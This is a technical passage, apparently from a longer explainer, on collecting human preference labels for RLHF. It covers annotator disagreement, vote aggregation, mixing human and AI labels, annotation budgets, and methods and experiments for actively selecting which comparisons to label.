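Developers still use human comparisons. In its report on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic says crowd workers choose between outputs, evaluate safety, and try to provoke bad behaviour. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on human comparisons. Such reports rarely reveal how much of the training signal comes from people. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers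 disclose, found no information in the work that followed Llama 2 on how human preferences entered the training.

Public datasets show how the comparisons are used. In HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset, professional annotators compared replies and explained their judgements in writing. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used part of it to train reward models and another part to check whether the models evaluated replies as people had. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), each training prompt came with two to six human annotations of example replies. The researchers tried showing these annotations to an AI judge scoring new replies to the same prompt, and also used them to train a reward model that could score replies without them.

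People are also needed to check the AI judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, and four of the five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With so few judgements, the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

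### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a customer writes, "If my parcel is lost, I want my money back," and one annotator labels this a refund request but another doesn't. The firm can resolve the disagreement by adding a rule that conditional requests count as refund requests, which both annotators can then apply. The close agreement among Google's ad experts shows how consistent such labels can become.

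Some classification tasks can't be settled like this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the boundary between hate speech and merely offensive speech, where annotators may have different thresholds. Each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one split could reflect a difference in values or one person misreading the post.

Comparisons have the same problem more often. Two annotators may choose different replies to the kettle complaint because one overlooked a false promise, because the complaint was ambiguous, or because one prefers brief replies and the other thorough ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that an annotator may have no preference at all, and calls the resulting choice a response with no signal. Someone who must choose between two nearly identical apologies will still click on one.

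The share of disagreement that comes from carelessness probably depends on the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons of summaries and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so much of the disagreement must have come from details that one of them had missed or weighed differently at first. Discussion would probably do less to settle whether a reply is too chatty, because that can't be checked against a source as a summary can.

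Experts can also disagree with each other. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. A split between two experts leaves no majority, so the tie-breaking rule determines about half of the "expert" labels.

### Majority labels or individual votes

Suppose 60% of annotators would choose draft A and 40% draft B. If the firm asks three people about each such pair and keeps the majority answer, A wins 65% of the time. With 25 people, A wins 85% of the time.

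If A really is better and the 40% who chose B made a mistake, majority voting removes errors, and larger panels remove more of them. But if 40% of people prefer replies like B, the true share who prefer A is 60%, and larger panels make the labels less accurate. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the firm can't tell whether voting helps until it knows why its annotators disagree.

For OpenAI's summaries, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The figure would have been about 81% if the researchers had always been right and the annotators had made independent mistakes, equally often on every pair. Some pairs were presumably hard for everyone, and the researchers made mistakes too. Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not help.

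The improvement also required three times as many judgements. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which labelling more items works better than relabelling the same ones, under certain assumptions and with a large enough budget. The firm could ask for one judgement on most comparisons and use repeated judgements on a small sample to find careless annotators and unclear guidelines.

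The alternative to a majority label is to keep every vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns votes into fractions, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. If three annotators choose A, one chooses B and one calls it a tie, the label is 0.7. For a label of 0.6, the reward model's loss becomes

−0.6 · ln P(A preferred) − 0.4 · ln P(B preferred)

This is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Later researchers can also use the individual votes to test other ways of combining them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority but publish the dissenting opinions.

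Even when the votes are recorded correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the policy can end up rarely producing the reply a minority prefers, because the objective favours the reply with the higher average score. Suppose A is a brief reply, preferred by 60% of customers, and B is a detailed one, preferred by the other 40%. If the reference model writes each half the time, the best policy's probability of writing A is 1.5^(1/β) times its probability of writing B. With β = 1, the assistant writes the brief reply 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the customers who prefer detail almost never get it.

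For some disagreements this is fine. If most annotators know that the firm doesn't refund late parcels and a few don't, the assistant should never promise a refund, however large the minority. It does harm when groups want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups, and describes attempts to replace the single reward with personalised rewards or objectives that account for each group. It would be simpler for the customer-service firm to let customers choose the length of the reply.

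Replacing people with models doesn't remove the disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.33 between reward models' scores and average human ratings across all items. On subsets of the items with the most human disagreement by one measure, it ranged from 0.34 to almost zero. AI judges' scores also tended to match the average human rating less well on such items.

### Dividing the labels between people and AI

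One way to combine the two is to let models label the easy items. *ARC* (2026) used two language models to sort conversation examples into four strategies. The researchers accepted a label if both models chose it with confidence above 0.85, or if the models disagreed and one was much more confident. Three trained annotators voted on the unclear cases. This saves the most work, but the annotators never see a confident mistake that both models share.

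*CropReward* (2026) avoids that risk but requires more human work. It collected preferences for 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs and had five AI judges vote on each pair. The votes only decided how many people would look at the pair: two if the judges were unanimous, four if four judges agreed or the vote split three to one to one, and six if the judges were more divided. People supplied every final label without seeing the AI votes. If they disagreed, another person reviewed the pair.

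In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They use the distribution of the reward model's scores on the same dataset to find labels that are probably wrong, and people correct them. The process repeats with the corrected data. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human annotation while removing most of the human work. Because the method looks for labels that clash with the pattern in the rest, it should work better for scattered mistakes than for a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

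Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide the AI as well as to check it. They started from public comparisons whose existing labels were of uneven quality, and ran eight rounds:

1. They trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled comparison, they retrieved similar ones from the unverified pool. They took up to eight where the model was wrong and fewer where it was right. If the model gave the correct choice a probability of 0.7, for instance, they took three.
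3. A group of language models labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

Annotators added more human labels as the rounds went on. This counts as active learning because the reward model's errors determined which comparisons were labelled next, but most of the labels came from an AI. After about a million comparisons, the researchers had the models filter the rest without human help. They kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model they compared it with averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters.

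Parts of the first round were repeated to measure what the people contributed. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts gained 0.9 points over using the models without those examples.

How annotators worked mattered just as much. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good reply should contain, and to 3.2 under the full procedure, which also required them to search the web for facts and have code run. The notes came from a language model, and annotators could consult AI assistants, so a "human" label here is one for which a person made the final decision. For the customer-service firm,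 this suggests that giving annotators the refund policy could help more than buying extra comparisons.

The 0.1-point result is a poor guide to what AI labels can do now, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale and AI judges have improved a lot since. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes strong judges as better than ordinary reward models on unfamiliar inputs but much more expensive to run.

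Combining human and AI labels can also unintentionally remove human opinions. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* had a large language model evaluate each training pair and discarded pairs where the model's preference contradicted the dataset's label. This removes labelling errors, but it also removes cases where people consistently disagree with the model, which are the cases an AI judge could learn most from. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) pays more attention to such disagreements. It has people label selected comparisons and an AI supply probabilities for the rest, then measures how well the result serves people with different preferences. Some selection rules choose the annotator as well as the comparison.

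### An illustrative budget

This example uses invented figures to show why the same percentage saving can matter much more in one project than in the other. The firm asks two experts to label each of 500 messages, at one minute per label. For the assistant, it collects 20,000 comparisons, each made by one annotator in five minutes.

| | Refund classifier | Customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 1,000 | 20,000 |
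| Total time | About 17 hours | About 1,670 hours |
| Time saved if active selection halves the number of items | About 8 hours | About 830 hours |

Annotating for the assistant takes 100 times as long because it needs 20 times as many judgements and each takes five times as long. Neither ratio holds for all RLHF projects. Christiano and colleagues' annotators, for example, needed only seconds per comparison.

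Testing adds to both totals. A random test set of 1,000 messages would take one expert another 17 hours, as much as all the training labels, but the firm could use it again for later classifiers. Each new version of the assistant needs fresh comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates the number needed to detect a preference as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. If people prefer the new assistant 56% of the time, the firm needs about 731 judgements, or 61 hours. For a win rate of 52%, it needs about 6,600 judgements, or roughly 550 hours. A test with 500 judgements that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that the two versions are equally good.

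### Waiting between rounds

With random selection from a fixed pool, the firm can hand out all the work on the first day. With active selection, labelling has to pause between batches while the model retrains and scores the remaining candidates. These pauses hardly matter for the refund classifier, because five rounds of 100 messages involve only four of them, and a small classifier may need only minutes for each.

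For the assistant, however, ten annotators working seven hours a day would finish 20,000 comparisons in about 24 working days. If the firm instead divided the work into ten rounds and needed two days after each of the first nine to update the reward model and the policy and generate new drafts, the pauses would add 18 days. Even if active selection halved the number of comparisons, the project would take 30 days instead of 24. If the firm paid the annotators during the pauses, it would pay for 1,260 idle hours to save about 830 hours of work. It would pay for fewer hours overall only if each pause were shorter than about 1.3 days.

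Most of this waiting is avoidable. Annotators can work on one batch while the models train on the previous one, although the selection then relies on a slightly outdated model. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it central to practical RLHF that the agent can keep learning without waiting for the annotator, who doesn't have to be present all the time. The firm can also use fewer rounds, or update only the reward model between them. If it already collects comparisons from a new policy every week, as Meta did, its schedule includes these pauses, and active selection adds only the time needed to generate and score extra candidates.

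That time can still be a nuisance when people chat with the model live. Anthropic's best-of-16 system had to write and score 16 drafts before showing the annotator a reply. Annotators complained that it was slower than the other models, so Anthropic raised their pay.

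## Choosing which comparisons to label in RLHF

In RLHF, the policy has to generate drafts before anyone can choose which pairs to label. If it generates 16 drafts for each of the firm's 100,000 messages, each message has 120 possible pairs, so the firm has 12 million comparisons to choose from and can label only 20,000. These comparisons also go out of date, because the policy generates different drafts after each round of training.

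The firm can choose which prompt to ask about, which two replies to show and which annotator to ask. Most methods make only some of these choices. Ji and colleagues' method, for example, selects the replies but uses whatever prompts arrive.

Sometimes a project can draw its comparisons from existing data instead of generating new behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) cut clips from existing recordings, mostly of simulated robots, and selected pairs for comparison. With this approach, a real robot would not have to try anything unsafe just to give labellers something to compare.

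### Disagreement about the winner

The simplest score uses a committee of reward models, like the committees for classifiers. If a share v of the models predicts that draft A will win, the variance of their votes is

v(1 − v)

With five models, a 3–2 split scores 0.24, a 4–1 split scores 0.16 and a unanimous vote scores 0. With three models, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, every split vote scores 0.22, so all the pairs on which the models disagree are tied.

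Votes also don't reflect confidence. Two models that give draft A probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 split their votes as evenly as two models at 0.99 and 0.01. Information gain, the score behind BALD, separates these cases because it is high only when confident predictions contradict one another. It is 0.92 bits for the models at 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.0003 bits for the models at 0.51 and 0.49, which both predict a near tie.

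Shin and colleagues tested both scores with a simulated annotator. On many standard tasks, policies trained on the recorded data did about as well when every reward was set to zero, so the reward hardly mattered. On the five tasks where it clearly mattered, choosing pairs by committee disagreement led to a better policy than choosing them at random on four, and choosing by information gain did so on three. They also estimated uncertainty with dropout, which takes less compute because it runs one model several times with different parts of its last layer switched off. With dropout, disagreement beat random selection on one of the five tasks, and information gain on none. These results are averages of only three runs, but the quality of the uncertainty estimate seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score.

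Another option that takes little compute is to estimate uncertainty only for the reward model's last layer, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) do in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. In their language-model version, this layer has about 512 parameters. After normal training, they measure how sharply the loss rises as these parameters move away from their fitted values. Where it rises slowly, many different values fit the comparisons, so uncertainty is high. The method needs only one reward model, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

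### Designing comparisons like experiments

Statisticians have long studied how to choose experiments that pin down unknown quantities, and the same mathematics applies to comparisons. Liu and colleagues set it out for a reward model that scores a reply as a weighted sum of features, such as its friendliness or its level of detail. Write Δ for the list of differences between the two replies' features, and p for the predicted probability that the annotator picks draft A. The Fisher information measures how precisely the comparison determines the weights:

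p(1 − p) · Δ Δᵀ

| Predicted probability of draft A | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one even pair, if Δ is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 |

Close calls are therefore the most informative when feature differences are equal. But two nearly identical apologies are also a close call, and comparing them is almost useless because the feature difference Δ is close to zero. Comparing replies that differ a lot but seem about equally good is more informative, such as a brief reply that offers a replacement and a warm, detailed one that offers a repair.

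If two replies differ in only one feature, the score gap between them is the feature's weight times the size of the difference, Δ. A larger difference therefore makes the labeller's choice more predictable, unless the feature doesn't affect people's choices. The information from a label, Δ²p(1 − p), is highest at a score gap of about 2.4, where p, the probability that the labeller picks the higher-scoring reply, is 0.92. In this case, a pair with a fairly clear preference is more informative than an evenly matched one.

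A batch of comparisons also needs variety. D-optimal design adds up the information from all the comparisons and picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which keeps the range of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose earlier comparisons provided 4 units of information about the weight on friendliness and 1 unit about the weight on detail. The determinant is 4 × 1 = 4. Another unit about friendliness would raise it to 5, while one about detail would raise it to 8, so the firm should ask about detail.

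Because p depends on the weights that the firm wants to learn, in practice the firm uses its current estimate. For a neural network, the formula is also only a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good that approximation is.

### Why clear gaps may be better for the policy

A comparison can improve the reward model a lot but barely change the policy. In DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, each comparison initially pushes the policy towards the annotator's choice with a strength of 0.5. If 90% of annotators would pick draft A, the average push towards A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they are evenly split, the pushes cancel out. A reward model would still learn from the even split that the drafts are equally good, but equal rewards would not push the policy towards either draft.

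Labels are also noisier when people disagree about which reply is better. If 90% of people prefer the same reply, a single label will usually match that preference, but a label on a near-tie is close to random. In experiments with language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that selection rules that often paired two strong replies did worse than random selection, which it attributes to the small gaps in quality between the replies.

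### Choosing the annotator

Some annotators follow the shared standard more consistently than others. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this, which gives annotator j a reliability β_j:

P(annotator j prefers A to B) = sigmoid( β_j · (r(A) − r(B)) )

The Fisher information is then β_j² · p(1 − p) · Δ Δᵀ, with p calculated for that annotator. On an even pair, an annotator with a reliability of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a reliability of 1. But on a pair with a score gap of 2, the factor in front of Δ Δᵀ is 0.07 for the more reliable annotator and 0.10 for the other. The more reliable annotator picks the better draft 98% of the time, so their choices confirm the order but provide little information about the size of the gap.

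The firm should therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together, and send close comparisons to its most consistent annotators. Liu and colleagues have developed a method that chooses both together using D-optimal design. They point out that many other methods assume an annotator is equally reliable on every topic, although someone who knows the refund policy well may know little about kettles.

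Reliability in this model means agreement with a single shared reward. An annotator who consistently prefers brief replies, when most colleagues prefer detailed ones, would get a low β. If the firm then asked that person less often, it would learn less about what a minority of its customers want.

### Learning the reward or finding the best policy

Choosing comparisons by their disagreement or information scores reduces uncertainty about the reward wherever it is large. But the firm wants a good assistant, and it can find the best policy without knowing the reward accurately everywhere. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) bases its selection rule on this idea.

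They illustrate it with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot has only four moves, and it doesn't know the person's tastes but can ask for a rating of each food. Given the walls around it, only two routes could be the best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the choice is between the apple and the corn:

(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn

A rule designed to learn all the rewards equally well selects questions about all four foods. Two questions are enough to choose the route, because the cherry's reward cancels out and the robot won't collect the pear on either route.

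The method needs a set of policies that might turn out to be the best. To get them, Lindner and colleagues draw several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and train a policy for each. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a technique from 1933 that makes choices according to a random draw from current beliefs. Selection then takes two steps:

1. Find the two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the difference in total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain, as measured by its entropy.
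2. Ask the question whose answer has the highest information gain about that difference.

Suppose the variance of the robot's estimate of each rating is 9 for the cherry and the pear and 1 for the apple and the corn. If the robot targets the most uncertain reward, it asks about the cherry or the pear. But the difference in reward between the two routes depends only on the apple and the corn, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 if the ratings are independent. An exact rating for the cherry would leave this variance at 2, while one for the apple would reduce it to 1. Under the two-step rule, the robot therefore asks about the apple or the corn.

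Lindner and colleagues also considered asking directly which policy is best. They decided against this because it would require a probability for every possible policy and would waste questions on policies that are almost equally good, where a wrong choice hardly matters.

### How well the two-step rule worked

The clearest results come from a task in which a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated annotator rated clips of the robot's behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, which is how much less reward the resulting policy earned than one trained on the true reward.

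| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Two-step rule, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Two-step rule, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing comparisons by information gain about the reward worked no better than random selection here, because it spread them over the whole corridor. The two-step rule first selected clips near the start, where the early policies stayed, and then clips further along as the policies improved. It produced much better policies even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

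It was also slower than the other rules, which took two to three hours per run. Its runs took about 40 hours with frequent updates to the candidate policies, and 10 to 20 hours with a single update.

On a simpler driving task with comparisons between whole drives, the two-step rule was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. Lindner and colleagues then tried a neural-network version on eight simulated robotics tasks similar to those of Christiano and colleagues, with 1,400 simulated comparisons. On average, it learned good policies faster than random selection. It was clearly better on a hopping robot, about equal on a walking robot and worse on HalfCheetah, a running robot. The method also trained three extra candidate policies, which made training take four times as long. Some of the clips for comparison came from these policies, which usually helped, so part of the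 advantage may come from having better clips to choose from rather than from ranking them better.

The focus on a single task also has a drawback. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may not generalise to other environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a flight-booking example. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In the training example, the best choice is a $7 nonstop flight, which the agent can identify once it learns that she dislikes stopovers. It never learns how she feels about overnight flights, and later books one that she doesn't want.

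Mindermann and colleagues therefore also ask about options that are not the best. They have Alice choose between a reward function that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight, and her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations with 20 questions, selected questions led to much better decisions in new situations than random questions. The customer assistant is more like the flight-booking agent than the food-collecting robot, because it gets new messages every day. The firm can reasonably ignore differences that could never affect a reply, but not those that don't affect today's replies and could affect later ones.

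### Learning as much as possible or losing as little as possible

Research on dueling bandits also offers rules for choosing pairs, but many of these rules have a different goal. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly shows a user two of K options and records which the user prefers. In the contextual version, the best option depends on the situation, just as the best reply depends on the customer's message.

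A well-known method is Double Thompson Sampling, from Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*. Applied to 16 drafts for one message, it works roughly like this:

1. For each pair of drafts, the program draws a plausible win probability from a Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1) distribution.
2. Among the drafts that could still be the best, it picks the one that beats the most others according to these draws.
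3. It makes new draws and picks the draft with the best chance against the one from step 2, leaving out drafts that almost certainly beat it.
4. The user compares the two, and the program updates the record of wins and losses.

If draft A has won three of four comparisons with draft B, the distribution for A's probability of beating B is Beta(4, 2). Its average is 0.67, but a value drawn from it has a 19% chance of being below 0.5, so a draft with a few early losses still gets more comparisons.

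Wu and Liu point out that a good dueling-bandit algorithm eventually compares the winner with itself. This comparison provides no information, but it makes sense if the aim is to minimise cumulative regret. Cumulative regret adds up how much worse the displayed options are than the best one, so showing a user the best option twice adds nothing to it.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, contrast cumulative regret with simple regret, which counts only the quality of the final recommendation. In a trial with seriously ill patients, every poor treatment does harm, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several creams before launch cares mostly about which cream it ends up selling.

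Keeping cumulative regret low provably conflicts with making an accurate final recommendation. To keep regret low, an algorithm can try poor options only a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The error in its final recommendation then shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the number of rounds, whereas testing every option equally often makes the error shrink exponentially. This result applies to long tests, and in short or moderate ones, algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can still give better recommendations than equal testing.

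Paid annotation resembles the cosmetics test, since a bad draft costs the firm no more than a good one of the same length. Collecting comparisons from live customers is closer to the medical trial, because every bad draft reaches someone who needs help. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) describes work by Sekhari and colleagues that minimises both regret and the number of questions.

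Language models need a modified Thompson sampling, because annotators rarely compare the same two replies often enough to build up a record of which one they prefer. Cercola and colleagues instead draw a random score for each reply according to the reward model's uncertainty, and take the reply with the highest score. They then choose its rival using a weighted mix of how strong the rival is and how uncertain the outcome would be. On a mathematical test function with two variables, an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons.

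### When random prompts can fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can leave the trained policy worse than the best policy by an amount that doesn't shrink. The proof constructs a difficult case that fits the customer-service firm fairly well.

Suppose the firm has 100,000 messages, each with two possible replies, and can afford to label 2,000 comparisons. The replies differ in two features. For 99,999 ordinary messages, the better reply has 1 more unit of the first feature and the same amount of the second. For the one unusual message, the better reply has 0.5 units less of the first feature and 0.87 units more of the second. The true reward weights the two features in the ratio 0.5 to 0.87, so the better reply's reward is higher by the same amount for every message.

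A random draw of 2,000 messages misses the unusual one 98% of the time. The reward model then puts all its weight on the first feature and scores the worse reply to the unusual message higher. Further comparisons on ordinary messages don't correct this. Das and colleagues show that this failure has a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N, where T is the number of comparisons and N is the number of messages, which gives 96% in this example.

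Their own method first finds the most uncertain pair of replies for each message, and then picks the message whose pair is the most uncertain of all. The uncertainty score is

√( Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ )

where H is the information from all comparisons so far. After one ordinary message, the unusual one scores highest because no comparison has yet tested the second feature. Those two comparisons would almost certainly be enough to get the reply to every message right.

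The result depends on measuring the gap at the worst message. On average, random selection makes only one wrong choice in 100,000 in this example. The argument is therefore strongest where rare messages matter a lot, such as a customer's report that a kettle gave her an electric shock.

Das and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap their method leaves at the worst message. The limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of comparisons, T, roughly halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with both features and weights bounded, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The limit also grows with √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the assumptions allow. If they allow a pair in which annotators prefer one response 99% of the time, √κ is at least 10, so the guarantee may be weak even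 when the method works well.

For numerical ratings, *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a family of problems in which choosing the contexts improves the regret bound by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, which corresponds to needing d times fewer samples.

### Guarantees that depend on the problem

A worst-case guarantee covers easy and hard problems alike, so it can't show how much a method gains when most pairs are easy. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove the first guarantee in this area that depends on the particular set of pairs. Their goal is to predict the better reply in every pair.

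They point out that a wide confidence interval doesn't always call for more labels. Suppose the firm is confident that the score gap between two drafts lies between 1 and 5. This interval is wide, but draft A is the better one throughout. For another pair, the gap lies between −0.5 and 1. This interval is narrower, but the better draft is still unknown. Zhao and Jun's simple rule picks the pair with the highest value of

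half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

The value is 2 − 3 = −1 for the pair with the wide interval and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the pair with the narrower interval, so the firm should ask about the second pair.

In one example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and every score gap is 1 except one, which is ε. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the simple rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 labels and the simple rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

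The general guarantee holds for a more complicated algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it calculates how to spread labels over the whole pool to settle the remaining pairs quickly. Labels for pairs already settled can help, because the pairs share features. The main term in the number of labels depends on how small the score gaps are compared with the uncertainty about them, and Zhao and Jun show that this term is close to the best possible when no gap is very large. At the end, annotators judge all the selected comparisons again, because the proof requires labels that did not influence the selection.

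The guarantee assumes a fixed pool of pairs, a correct linear model and no exact ties. The goal is also debatable. In the example with 200 labels, about half go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where only 52.5% of people prefer the better reply, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter to customers. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also correctly rank the replies below the best one, which a measure based only on the top reply doesn't capture.

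### Assumptions that fail for language models

The proofs treat the features as known and fixed. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so its features change with every update, and information they calculated in an earlier round may no longer apply. The set of possible replies isn't fixed either, since the policy keeps generating new ones.

Other problems are more practical. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) initially developed a method with a guarantee similar to that of Das and colleagues. It picks the prompt where the value of the best reply is most uncertain, then compares a promising reply with a random one. For a language model, a random reply would be a random string of tokens, which almost any sentence would beat, so they changed the method for language models. They also had to select in batches,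 and they had to estimate uncertainty with dropout because better estimates take too much memory.

Thompson sampling over policies, as in Lindner and colleagues' method, would require training several versions of the assistant. Sampling a few reward models and ranking existing drafts takes much less compute, but it compares only individual replies, not the policies that training would produce.

Finally, the theory usually assumes that the firm picks the highest-scoring reply from a list. In RLHF, the firm instead trains a policy against the reward model with a KL penalty, and an over-optimised policy can exploit reward-model errors that no comparison in the pool would reveal. Zhao and Jun describe the effect of reward-model quality on the finished language model as an open question.

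## Experiments on selecting comparisons for language models

Four studies from 2026 tested whether selecting comparisons helps train language models, and their results conflict. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. *AERO* roughly halved the number of comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that the most uncertain pairs trained worse policies than random pairs did, while pairs with a clear gap in quality trained much better ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) found no consistent gain over random pairs.

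All four used simulated annotators, and they differed in almost everything else:

| Study | Policy | Replies to choose from | Simulated annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 16 from the current policy | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Tulu 3, 8 billion | 30, each from a different model | Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters |
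| *AERO* | Llama and Qwen, 1 to 8 billion | 20 from the current policy | Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters |
| Oh and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 1.7 to 7 billion | Several from the current policy | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |

### The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model that had already gone through supervised training. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected one comparison per prompt. They compared four algorithms:

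1. **Offline RLHF** collects all the comparisons from the starting model, then fits the reward model and trains the policy.
2. **Periodic RLHF** works in rounds of 25,600 comparisons. Each round uses replies from the newest policy, then trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far.
3. **Online RLHF** makes a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons. The policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the algorithm picks two at random for comparison.
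4. **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, but picks the two replies on which 100 reward estimates disagree most.

The measure of quality was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 other prompts. The fourth algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

This saving combines the effects of online training and selection, so the whole factor of ten can't be attributed to active learning. The fourth algorithm did better than the third, and the gap between them shows what selection adds. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but don't quantify either effect's share of the saving. The fourth algorithm's reward model also had extra layers after the language model that the third's lacked, but this probably matters little, since similar layers did not improve the other algorithms.

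The result also provides little evidence about a firm that already updates its assistant every week or two. At 20,000 comparisons, periodic RLHF is still in its first round, so it is identical to offline RLHF. Shorter rounds might have captured part of the gain.

In earlier versions of online training, performance improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. The algorithm trains the policy on both replies in a pair and weights each by p − 0.5, where p is the reward model's probability that the reply beats the other one. If p is 0.7 for the better reply, the weights are +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to both weights. A constant of 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. The alternatives, lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy, gave worse results.

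The paper also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the results of the first and fourth algorithms:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. According to the fitted curves, a million comparisons with the fourth algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. The experiments stopped at 200,000, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the fourth algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold.

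### Uncertain pairs and clear gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* kept the training method fixed and changed only the pairs of replies. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote replies to about 60,000 prompts. The simulated annotator scored each reply from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and preferred the reply in each pair with the higher average.

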